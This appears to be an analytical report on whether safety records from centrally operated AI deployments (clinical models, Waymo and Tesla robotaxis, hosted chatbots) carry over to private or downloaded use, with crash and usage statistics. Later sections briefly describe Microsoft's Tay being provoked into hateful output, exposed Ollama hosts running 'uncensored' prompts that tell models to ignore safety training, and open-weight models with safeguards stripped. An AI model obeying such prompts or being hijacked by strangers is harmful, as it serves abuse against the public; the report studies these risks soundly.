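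Reviews of other kinds of medical model give mixed results. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports that models caught 77% of the relevant cases in internal tests and 73% in external ones. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* found a slightly higher average AUC in external tests (0.87) than in internal ones (0.83). But only 6 of its 30 studies included both kinds of test, so the two averages largely describe different models.

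### Retinal screening in Thailand

A model can also remain accurate and still work poorly for the people using it. Google developed a model that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses across eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The model rejected photographs below a certain quality, a sensible precaution against wrong answers. But some clinics had no properly darkened room for taking them, and about a fifth of the images were rejected. Patients whose photographs were rejected might have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections delayed results further.

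The model read usable photographs well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and found that the model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. A retina specialist also checked every image as a safety measure. The accuracy figure would therefore be useful to another clinic with similar cameras and patients, but the programme's safety record would transfer only to a clinic where specialists also checked every image.

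### Drugs that move from prescription to open sale

American drug regulation has a procedure for the moment when expert supervision ends. A doctor decides who should take a prescription drug, sets the dose and watches for problems. If the manufacturer wants to sell the drug over the counter, it may have decades of safety data, all from patients under a doctor's care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not treat those data as sufficient, since shoppers will have to make the doctor's decisions themselves. Depending on the drug, it asks for up to three kinds of study:

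1. In a *label comprehension study*, people read the proposed label and answer questions about invented cases, such as whether someone with liver disease should take the drug. The FDA advises including people who read poorly.
2. In a *self-selection study*, people apply the label to their own health and decide whether the drug is suitable for them. Researchers compare their decisions with their medical histories.
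3. In an *actual-use study*, people take the drug home and use it without supervision, while researchers record whether they follow the dose, heed the warnings and stop when they should.

Actual-use studies can outweigh a drug's good record under prescription. Doctors had prescribed lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, since 1987, but in 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 against selling it over the counter, largely because too many people in an actual-use study had chosen it when the label advised them not to. These studies can also record people's behavior inaccurately. When the FDA reviewed the contraceptive pill Opill, which it approved for over-the-counter sale in 2023, its staff found that about 30% of participants in the actual-use study had reported taking more pills than they had received.

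An AI developer could run similar studies before a distributed release. It could give the model and its documentation to a few dozen independent operators, offer no other help, and record which filters they install, what thresholds they set and whether they apply updates. Such a study might reveal mistakes like Michigan's choice of 6 as an alert score, which Epic considered unsuitable for most staff.

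External validation and actual-use studies provide little evidence about misuse. Hospitals are licensed institutions that the developer can identify, their staff decide how to respond to an alert, and hardly anyone gains by making a sepsis model fail. People in actual-use studies know that researchers are watching, and most of them want to treat a real complaint. Preventing deliberate misuse has required other measures. Pseudoephedrine is a safe enough decongestant for ordinary buyers, but criminals can turn it into methamphetamine, so since 2006 US federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and limit how much anyone can buy.

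## Crash records of robotaxi fleets and privately owned cars

Hospitals could check Epic's figures because each ran the model on its own patients. Nobody can yet check Waymo's or Tesla's driverless cars this way, because the two companies still operate all of them. The closest evidence is the crash records of Waymo's fleet, Tesla's small robotaxi service, and privately owned Teslas whose owners must watch the road while the software drives.

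### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million miles driven with no human in the driver's seat or elsewhere in the car as a driver, up to the end of June. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. They had roughly 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The advantage has held up as the fleet has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found an 85% reduction after 7.14 million miles in 2023, based on only about three injury crashes. Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes on their own, so its effect on deaths is still uncertain.

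These percentages depend on the benchmark as much as on the cars. Waymo builds its benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from state records for the counties where it operates.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and leaves freeways out of both sides of the comparison.
3. It raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.
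4. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

The weighting by neighbourhood is the same calculation a chatbot's provider would use to adjust for a new mix of requests. Without it, a taxi service that operates mostly downtown would look less safe than it is. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

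The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar overall result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA after crashes involving automated cars. Many of these reports describe contact so slight that no ordinary driver would call the police. The researchers merged duplicates, removed incidents off public roads or under manual control, and read the remaining 736. They judged that 22% were incidents a reasonable person would or might have reported.

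That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The method relies on judgement, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a crash, which raised Waymo's rate. To account for crashes that human drivers never report, their question leaves out Waymo's minor incidents, so they did not have to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count.

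### One operator in several cities

The two analyses disagree about individual cities.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Human crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Difference (IIHS) | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −84% |
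| Atlanta | not studied | not studied | not studied | −87% |

The Austin result is the easiest to explain because the IIHS figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. (Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the difference as 4% because of rounding.) Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin, and a benefit now appears there.

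Among the three large samples in the IIHS study, Waymo compares least favorably with human drivers in San Francisco, yet it compares most favorably there in its own figures. The IIHS result mainly reflects the human crash rate, which is apparently half as high around San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's crash rates were 1.56 in San Francisco and 1.10 in Phoenix, but these are based on only 25 and 31 crashes, so the gap could easily be chance. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the difference in human rates may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes reach the police. The IIHS data support that explanation. About 53% of police-reported human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if minor crashes in San Francisco often go unrecorded. Arizona also asks drivers to report damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000.

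For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show reductions of 81% in Phoenix, 77% in Los Angeles and 76% in San Francisco. The difference between cities nearly disappears, but these figures are based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

Waymo gets 90% for San Francisco because its benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo compares itself with drivers on the dense streets where its cars mostly operate, and adds unreported crashes to the benchmark. Both comparisons are defensible, but applying either percentage to a new city requires knowing which comparison produced it.

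A planner in a new city would do better to start from Waymo's own injury crash rate and compare it with that of local drivers than to assume an 82% reduction, because Waymo's rate varies less between cities than the human benchmark does. Across its five cities, Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Atlanta is the best recent test, because its roads and traffic patterns were new to the service. Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes there after 5.4 million miles and 87% fewer after 8.6 million.

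This is good evidence that safe driving in one city carries over to others, at least where it rarely snows. But it tests only part of what private ownership would change, because in every city the same company chose the roads, maintained the cars and provided help when the cars needed it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

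### What the fleet operator does that an owner may not

Waymo decides where its cars go. Neither comparison includes freeway miles, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS study areas happened on freeways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. This suggests that Waymo does more of its driving on slow roads than people do, but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published Waymo's mileage by speed limit. Someone who buys a self-driving car will want to take it on the freeway, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

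Fleet operators also have some choice about the weather their cars drive in. They can keep the cars parked through a storm and lose a day's fares, while a private owner may be halfway home when the storm begins and need the car to handle it or find somewhere safe to stop.

Upkeep matters more for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones. Teoh and colleagues note that their expensive sensors are often in exposed places, where a very minor impact can damage them and put the car out of action. Depot staff can repair or recalibrate a robotaxi's sensor, but an owner might leave a damaged one until the next service. The maker could have the car test its sensors and disable self-driving if they fail, but the fleet's crash record contains little evidence about how well such checks work without depot maintenance.

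Waymo says remote assistance is one reason it has been able to expand safely. The same software would have less help in a privately owned car if the buyer's subscription lapsed or the maker employed fewer remote agents per car.

Robotaxis are also more often empty than private cars. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of crashes, 31 had nobody inside. About 19% of the crashes with empty cars injured or may have injured someone, compared with 45% of those with passengers. If every car had been carrying people, the number of crashes with actual or possible injuries would have been about 40% higher. The same adjustment would lower Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 75%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and Waymo points out that crashes which set off an airbag, a measure that doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the car, are also down by 82%. The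 safety advantage would probably be smaller in private cars but still large.

Central ownership may help most with recalls. After the construction-zone incidents of 2026, Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways before it had filed the recall or found a fix. A carmaker that can update its cars remotely could also switch off freeway driving, but it might well wait for stronger evidence, because it would be taking a feature away from people who had paid for it, perhaps for months. Private cars also vary more than a fleet does. The Next Web reports that the computer in roughly four million older Teslas cannot support unsupervised driving, so a remedy that works on a new car may not work on an old one.

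### How close private ownership is

Waymo has given no date for personal cars with Toyota. Tesla already sells owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. Owners remain legally responsible for the car while using FSD, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

Tesla has repeatedly postponed the version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that needs no supervision. In April 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, guessed that it would reach customers' cars in the fourth quarter (Electrek, *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas*, 2026). By October the target was the second quarter of 2027, and even then an owner's car would drive unsupervised only as part of Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, inside the zones where that service runs and with Tesla in charge of the operation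 (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026). The service covers small parts of six American metropolitan areas, mostly keeps to slow roads, and still has a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla has not yet explained the earnings or insurance for owners who add their cars to the fleet (Mehrotra, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, 2026).

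Under this plan, the customer would own the car and Tesla would operate it, so the deployment would still be centrally operated. The fleet's crash record should therefore transfer fairly well. The main uncertainty would be the condition of the cars, which would spend part of their time in private garages and ordinary use.

Tesla's other plan could lead further from central control. *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company is looking for outside buyers to run fleets of the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel. Tesla has also talked of delivering some to ordinary customers by the end of 2026, although *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that these customers would not be able to use them. If outside fleets do buy the cars, the division of work will matter more than who owns the cars. Tesla remains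 the operator for most purposes if the buyer only parks and washes them, but a buyer that also decides when they are fit to drive and staffs the remote help is a new operator with no record of its own.

### Tesla's two records

Unlike Waymo, Tesla has both a robotaxi fleet and millions of private customers. Its crash records for the two are hard to compare because they differ in almost every respect that affects a crash rate.

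| | Robotaxi fleet | Owners' cars |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Safety monitors at first; since January 2026, many cars with nobody in charge on board | The owner, who must be ready to take over |
| Software | A modified version of FSD | The versions of FSD that Tesla gives customers |
| Roads | Small zones, mostly slow streets | Wherever owners choose to use it, with 58% of miles on highways |
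| Crashes counted | Those that federal rules require Tesla to report | "Major" ones that set off an airbag or similar device |
| Miles | Nearly 2 million driverless by September 2026 | More than 10 billion by May 2026 |

Tesla's Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and reported 14 crashes in its first eight months (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles by Tesla's own statistics, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often, even with a safety monitor in each car.

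That ratio is probably too harsh. Tesla detects minor collisions from sensor readings that come close to triggering the airbags or seat belts, while the federal reports can include gentler contact. But the monitors bias the comparison the other way, because they prevented an unknown number of crashes.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that cars with no monitor had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That claim does not rule out crashes that Tesla did not consider notable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts about three driverless crashes a month in the federal data from May to July. Even if the cars had not crashed at all in 380,000 miles, by the rule of three their true rate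 could be as high as about eight crashes per million miles, five times Tesla's estimate of the national rate for major collisions.

By the end of September, Motorhead had counted 24 driverless crashes, one of which put someone in hospital. Remote staff were driving the car in three of them, in most cases after it had stopped or been unable to continue on its own. Motorhead found no Waymo or Zoox report that described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. A private Tesla that got stuck in the same way would need either similar staff or an owner who could take over the driving, which a Cybercab owner could not do because the car has no steering wheel.

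Counts of Tesla's crashes can also combine crashes in service with crashes in testing. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the car's first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres per hour or less, while both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

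Tesla reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles that owners drive with FSD engaged, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver. In November 2025, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, examined an earlier edition of these figures. His article *New Tesla FSD safety data* objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. FSD's apparent advantage in that edition fell from a factor of 5.9 to 1.8 when the comparison was with Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic braking switched on.

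Koopman lists several other problems, most of which flatter the software:

- Tesla counts its own collisions when an airbag or a similar device goes off, but its national benchmark includes cars that were towed away without one.
- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active in the last five seconds. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, since a driver may take over in an emergency and still crash.
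- A very severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.
- Owners probably switch FSD on for easier stretches of road, and it reportedly switches off in bad sun glare.

Tesla defends the benchmark as the closest match in the government's data and says its comparison between Teslas is more direct. It has since given European regulators a more detailed version of that comparison. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. This is much better evidence than the national comparison, because the cars and sensors are alike and the figures separate quiet local streets from main roads. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, all of which influence when people choose to use the system.

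A change in the mix of roads can also change the overall crash rate by itself. Motorhead notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. Cities have more crashes per mile, so Tesla's overall crash rate would have risen even if its rate on each type of road had stayed the same.

The larger obstacle to applying the owners' record to a driverless car is that owners correct some of the software's mistakes. In the European document, Tesla attributes the low collision rate partly to drivers who take over when necessary, and argues that judging the system by its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software made a dangerous mistake every 53,000 miles and owners caught 99 out of every 100. The record would show one crash every 5.3 million miles, the rate Tesla reports. Without the owner, the rate would be a hundred times higher. The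 true figures may be much better, but a crash count cannot rule out these ones because it omits the mistakes that drivers corrected.

### Whether the driving skill carries over

The best argument for expecting Waymo's cars to stay safe under private ownership is the kinds of crash they avoid. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by its benchmark, and 2 injury crashes involving no other vehicle or pedestrian, compared with 72 predicted. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below the benchmark, and in most of those in the IIHS sample, another driver ran into the Waymo. The reduction is therefore largest where the car's own driving decides the outcome. Automated driving also removes the risk of a drunk driver or one looking at a phone, whoever owns the car. Cleaning at the depot does not explain why a car avoids someone running a red light,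 and remote agents, who only give advice, would usually be too slow to help.

This argument is persuasive for a well-maintained car with the same sensors and software as Waymo's robotaxis, on the kinds of street where Waymo already drives. It is weaker for freeways and snow, where Waymo has little or no record. Tesla uses different sensors and software from Waymo, so a buyer can't infer the safety of one company's car from the other's record.

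Koopman argues that Tesla's figures cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous switched on or switched off, but he does not predict that private self-driving cars will be dangerous. He says a fair comparison might find FSD more dangerous, "Or not". He also argues that a good average is not enough, because a car that rarely crashes may still have a specific fault that justifies a recall, as has already happened with FSD. He cites anecdotal evidence of drunk people relying on FSD, which is dangerous while the system needs an alert driver, but a car that needed no supervision would make the same people much safer.

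Tesla's plan to admit customers' cars to its fleet could provide some of the missing evidence. Company cars and private cars would drive in the same zones under the same operator, so a difference in their crash rates would largely reflect how owners look after their cars. Outsiders could make this comparison only if Tesla published the crashes and miles of each group.

### Crash reports without mileage

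Federal rules don't require robotaxi companies to report their mileage. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* proposes to renew these requirements for three years. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain that companies need not say how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. It can serve that purpose without mileage, because a regulator may need only a few similar crashes to suspect a fault. But nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports unless the company volunteers its mileage.

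The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared only Waymo with human drivers because its researchers did not have mileage for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In San Francisco, Cruise had 32 driverless crashes that the researchers judged serious enough to report, compared with Waymo's 25, but they could not tell from these counts whose cars were safer.

Crash counts can mislead without mileage, as Tesla's driverless service shows. Its reported crashes rose from three a month in the early summer to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead presents as a deterioration. But the service's total mileage grew from about 380,000 in July to nearly 2 million by the end of September. If both figures are right, the cars had about 15 crashes in the last 1.6 million miles, and the rate per mile fell. Outsiders can estimate this rate only because Tesla mentioned the two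 mileage totals to investors.

The senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds crash details as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deaths in the federal filings but found that redactions left it unclear what the public could learn from the records. Autopilot is older and simpler than FSD, so which system was in use matters when judging FSD's safety.

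Private ownership would widen these gaps. A fleet operator can inspect every car at the depot and knows how far each has driven. A carmaker depends on the car's data connection or the owner to learn of a crash, so a lower crash count might partly reflect undetected crashes. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation. For private cars, the figures would also need to separate company-run miles from owner-run ones. NHTSA plans a rule that would identify measures for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving, according to a notice from the OMB, the White House budget office, but the first step is only to ask for public comment.

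### Safer cars that people drive further

Even a correct crash rate per mile would not settle whether private self-driving cars reduce the number of crashes, because people may travel more when they don't have to drive. If a car has a fraction s fewer crashes per mile and its owner covers a fraction g more miles, the total changes by a factor of

(1 − s) × (1 + g)

If a car has 20% fewer crashes per mile but is driven 30% further, total crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The safety benefit disappears once driving increases by s / (1 − s), where s is the fractional reduction in crashes per mile. That is a 25% increase in driving for a car that is 20% safer, and a 100% increase for one that is 50% safer.

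Extra driving is a much smaller worry for a car as safe as Waymo's record suggests. A car with 80% fewer crashes per mile would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before total crashes rose. This assumes that the extra miles are as safe as the others and do not add enough traffic to endanger anyone else. Waymo therefore understates its case when it says that an increase of more than 80% in total driving would cancel its benefit.

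A taxi fleet provides little evidence of how much further people would travel in self-driving cars they owned. A passenger pays for every ride, while an owner who has already bought the car might accept a longer commute, sleep through an overnight journey or send the car home empty to avoid paying for parking. The research Waymo cites, in which self-driving cars reduce total traffic, concerns shared vehicles. If private cars were also less safe per mile than the fleet, because of poor upkeep or harder roads, fewer extra miles would be enough to cancel the safety benefit.

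## Studies of who uses hosted and downloaded models, and for what

A chatbot's record with one group of users may not show how another group will use it, as Microsoft found in 2016. The company had run a chatbot called XiaoIce in China since 2014, and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote on its blog that some 40 million people were using it, as Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts. According to Fortune (2016), Lee said XiaoIce's success had made Microsoft wonder whether a similar bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". In March 2016 the company put an American counterpart, Tay, on Twitter. Users soon had it sending hateful messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Lee blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked.

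XiaoIce's record did not predict what happened on Tay's first day, but the two bots differed in more than their users. Tay was a separate system that worked in English. XiaoIce had learned from text on China's heavily censored internet, where, Fortune suggests, local watchdogs would probably have shut down anyone who tried to provoke it. Microsoft also filtered a range of topics on XiaoIce, as a spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2016) that November. Nobody knows how much each difference contributed. Neither bot was a distributed release, since Microsoft operated both. Still, the case suggests that a record covering millions of people is of little use for predicting attacks if hardly any of those people were attackers.

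Reweighting an old failure rate requires knowing what share of requests each kind made up before and after a change. Researchers have begun to measure parts of both sets of shares for language models.

### What people ask hosted assistants

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Harvard published a study of how people use ChatGPT. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Software sorted the messages by topic, and no human read them. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and help with schoolwork, made up about 29% of use. Writing and seeking information made up 24% each. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that programming made up only 4.2%.

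Within a year, the share for writing had fallen from 36% and the share for seeking information had risen from 14%. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that use outside work grew from about half of conversations to 73%.

OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly, and the latest include messages from September 2026. A new feature can change the mix of uses by itself. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after an improved image generator arrived in April 2026.

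The results also depend on where researchers find the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined Australian users' conversations in WildChat, which researchers collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share the conversations. The usage shares it reports differ a good deal from OpenAI's.

| Kind of request | ChatGPT worldwide | Australian users in WildChat |
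|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| Seeking information | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| Writing | 21.5% | 33.2% |
| Technical help | 8.5% | 9.0% |

Another 16.7% of the Australian conversations were self-expression. Nationality is probably not the main reason for the Australian mix, since *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found a mix close to OpenAI's worldwide figures in conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. How people reached the model and when they used it are likelier explanations. In those four countries, writing and technical help dominated early use of ChatGPT, and in Brazil writing briefly exceeded 40%. WildChat's conversations go back to 2023. A developer that studies the first few months after a release may therefore misjudge later use.

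Claude's mix of uses is different again. Coding made up 36% of the sample in a September 2025 report by Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was still the top use in February 2026, at 35% of a sample of one million conversations from the Claude app and Anthropic's API. That is about eight times programming's share of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted conversations, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Hosted assistants therefore have no typical usage profile that another company could adopt as its own.

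The mix of uses on a single service can also change within months. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays. Using November's figures to forecast February's would have overestimated coursework's share by more than half.

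An API may be the best hosted comparison for some distributed uses, because a firm that builds a downloaded model into its own software is probably more like an API customer than like someone chatting in an app. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that people on the Claude app were learning, revising their work or getting feedback in just over half of conversations, while most API traffic was automated. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) makes such a comparison easier by giving separate monthly figures for the app and the API.

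### What people use open-weight models for

OpenRouter forwards requests to many hosts and handles both open-weight and closed models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that passed through it, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic. Role-play made up about 52% of the open-weight models' tokens, and programming made up 15% to 20%.

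Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play because people can customise them and they often have fewer content filters. The role-play category is broad, and across all models on the service, nearly 60% of its tokens were labelled as role-playing games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content.

Closed models also get a lot of role-play. In late 2025 they handled 42% of it and open models the other 58%. These figures allow a rough estimate of role-play's share of closed-model use:

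1. Open models had about a third of all tokens, and 52% of those were role-play, so role-play on open models made up about 17% of OpenRouter's traffic.
2. If that was 58% of all role-play, role-play on closed models made up about 12.5% of the traffic.
3. Closed models had the other two thirds of the traffic, so role-play was about 19% of their use.

By this estimate, role-play is two to three times as common on open models as on closed ones. Both figures come from the same service and use the same labels, so this comparison is fairer than one between OpenRouter's open models and ChatGPT.

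OpenRouter classified only about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People planning something harmful would presumably decline to share theirs. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Many applications begin every request with the same standing instructions, so the labels may often describe the application instead of what the user wanted.

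Token shares also differ from the request shares used in the reweighting formula. Programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, far more than other prompts. Suppose a coding request uses 20,000 tokens and any other request uses 2,000. If coding accounts for half of all tokens, it accounts for only 9% of requests. A provider that put the token share into the formula would give coding more than five times its proper weight.

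People also use different open models for different purposes. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of the tokens for Alibaba's Qwen models. For a developer about to publish a coding model, Qwen's figures are a better starting point than the average for open models.

Newer data show the same general pattern. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analysed 380 trillion OpenRouter tokens from January 2024 to April 2026 to study share prices. At the end of that period, programming made up 37% of labelled tokens across all models and technology 26%, followed by role-play and science. Programming and role-play still made up a larger share of use for open-weight models than for closed ones. But the exact shares change quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues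 had found that programming rose from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November.

The platform has changed even more. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in a single week of November 2026, twice as many as the entire 2025 study covered, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. One DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of them. The investor Tunguz puts the open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic in 2026 at 69.1%, counting only models identified as open or closed. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a share of 56% in August on a similar service run by Vercel. The 52% figure for role-play therefore describes a much smaller market than today's.

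A minority of customers also dominates the totals. In the data that Borri and colleagues used, the median account had made 56 requests in its lifetime, while the mean was 1,127. If a few large role-play applications switched to another service, the published shares could change a lot even if most people kept using models in the same way.

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's language-model tokens, and its customers are disproportionately developers. Its data exclude model developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models people run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people are especially likely to run small models themselves, so a falling share for small models on OpenRouter may not mean people use them less. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) says that cloud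 companies such as Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-model use, but he has not seen them break down usage by type of model. He calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

### What scans of the internet find

Some self-hosted models are visible from the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys, found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

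Far fewer hosts were reachable at any one time. In the scans, 36% of all the hosts appeared only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 21,100 hosts in a one-day snapshot.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. SentinelLABS considers exposed hosts with this ability the most serious risk it found, because a stranger could tell the model to take actions as well as write text. But some owners may never have connected any tools, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of these hosts where a model could act on other systems.

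There is much less evidence of removed safeguards. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety training. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could count only prompts that the hosts revealed. The count would also miss a host that ran a retrained model with an ordinary prompt.

Even if the count were complete, the share of hosts with "uncensored" prompts would not give the share of harmful requests, because the scans recorded which models were installed, not what anyone asked them. An attacker can send requests to a stranger's exposed machine, so one host could receive thousands of spam-writing jobs while hundreds of others sit idle.

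These studies show how far the models in use differ from the ones developers test. About 72% of the compressed formats that SentinelLABS observed used 4 bits per weight. The most common format, on 48% of hosts, was Q4_K_M, which changed refusal rates by no more than 3 points in Kadadekar's tests. The leading model families on these hosts were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, often in small versions that fit on ordinary hardware. In the 2025 OpenRouter study, DeepSeek had the most open-weight traffic. People who run models at home and customers of a routing service therefore use partly different models, probably for different purposes.

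Exposed machines are also an unrepresentative sample of self-hosted ones. Ollama is private by default, so the scans missed all owners who kept that setting, as well as machines behind company firewalls and machines running other programs. The scans would miss a hospital that had secured its server properly, and people who want to hide misuse also have good reason to keep their machines private.

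### Altered copies and ordinary uses

Casper and colleagues mention "thousands" of text models with disabled safeguards on Hugging Face. This count is rough and doesn't measure how many people use the models. Several could be copies of the same altered model in different formats.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. A company may download a model once and use it to answer a million requests, while an automated test may download the same model every night without answering any. People also download models out of curiosity or to study their safety. A developer could compare downloads of altered and original copies to get a rough idea of demand, but the ratio would not show how much each is used.

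The evidence of harm is better for modified image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. So one harmful use can depend heavily on modified models even if most people who download image generators have harmless aims.

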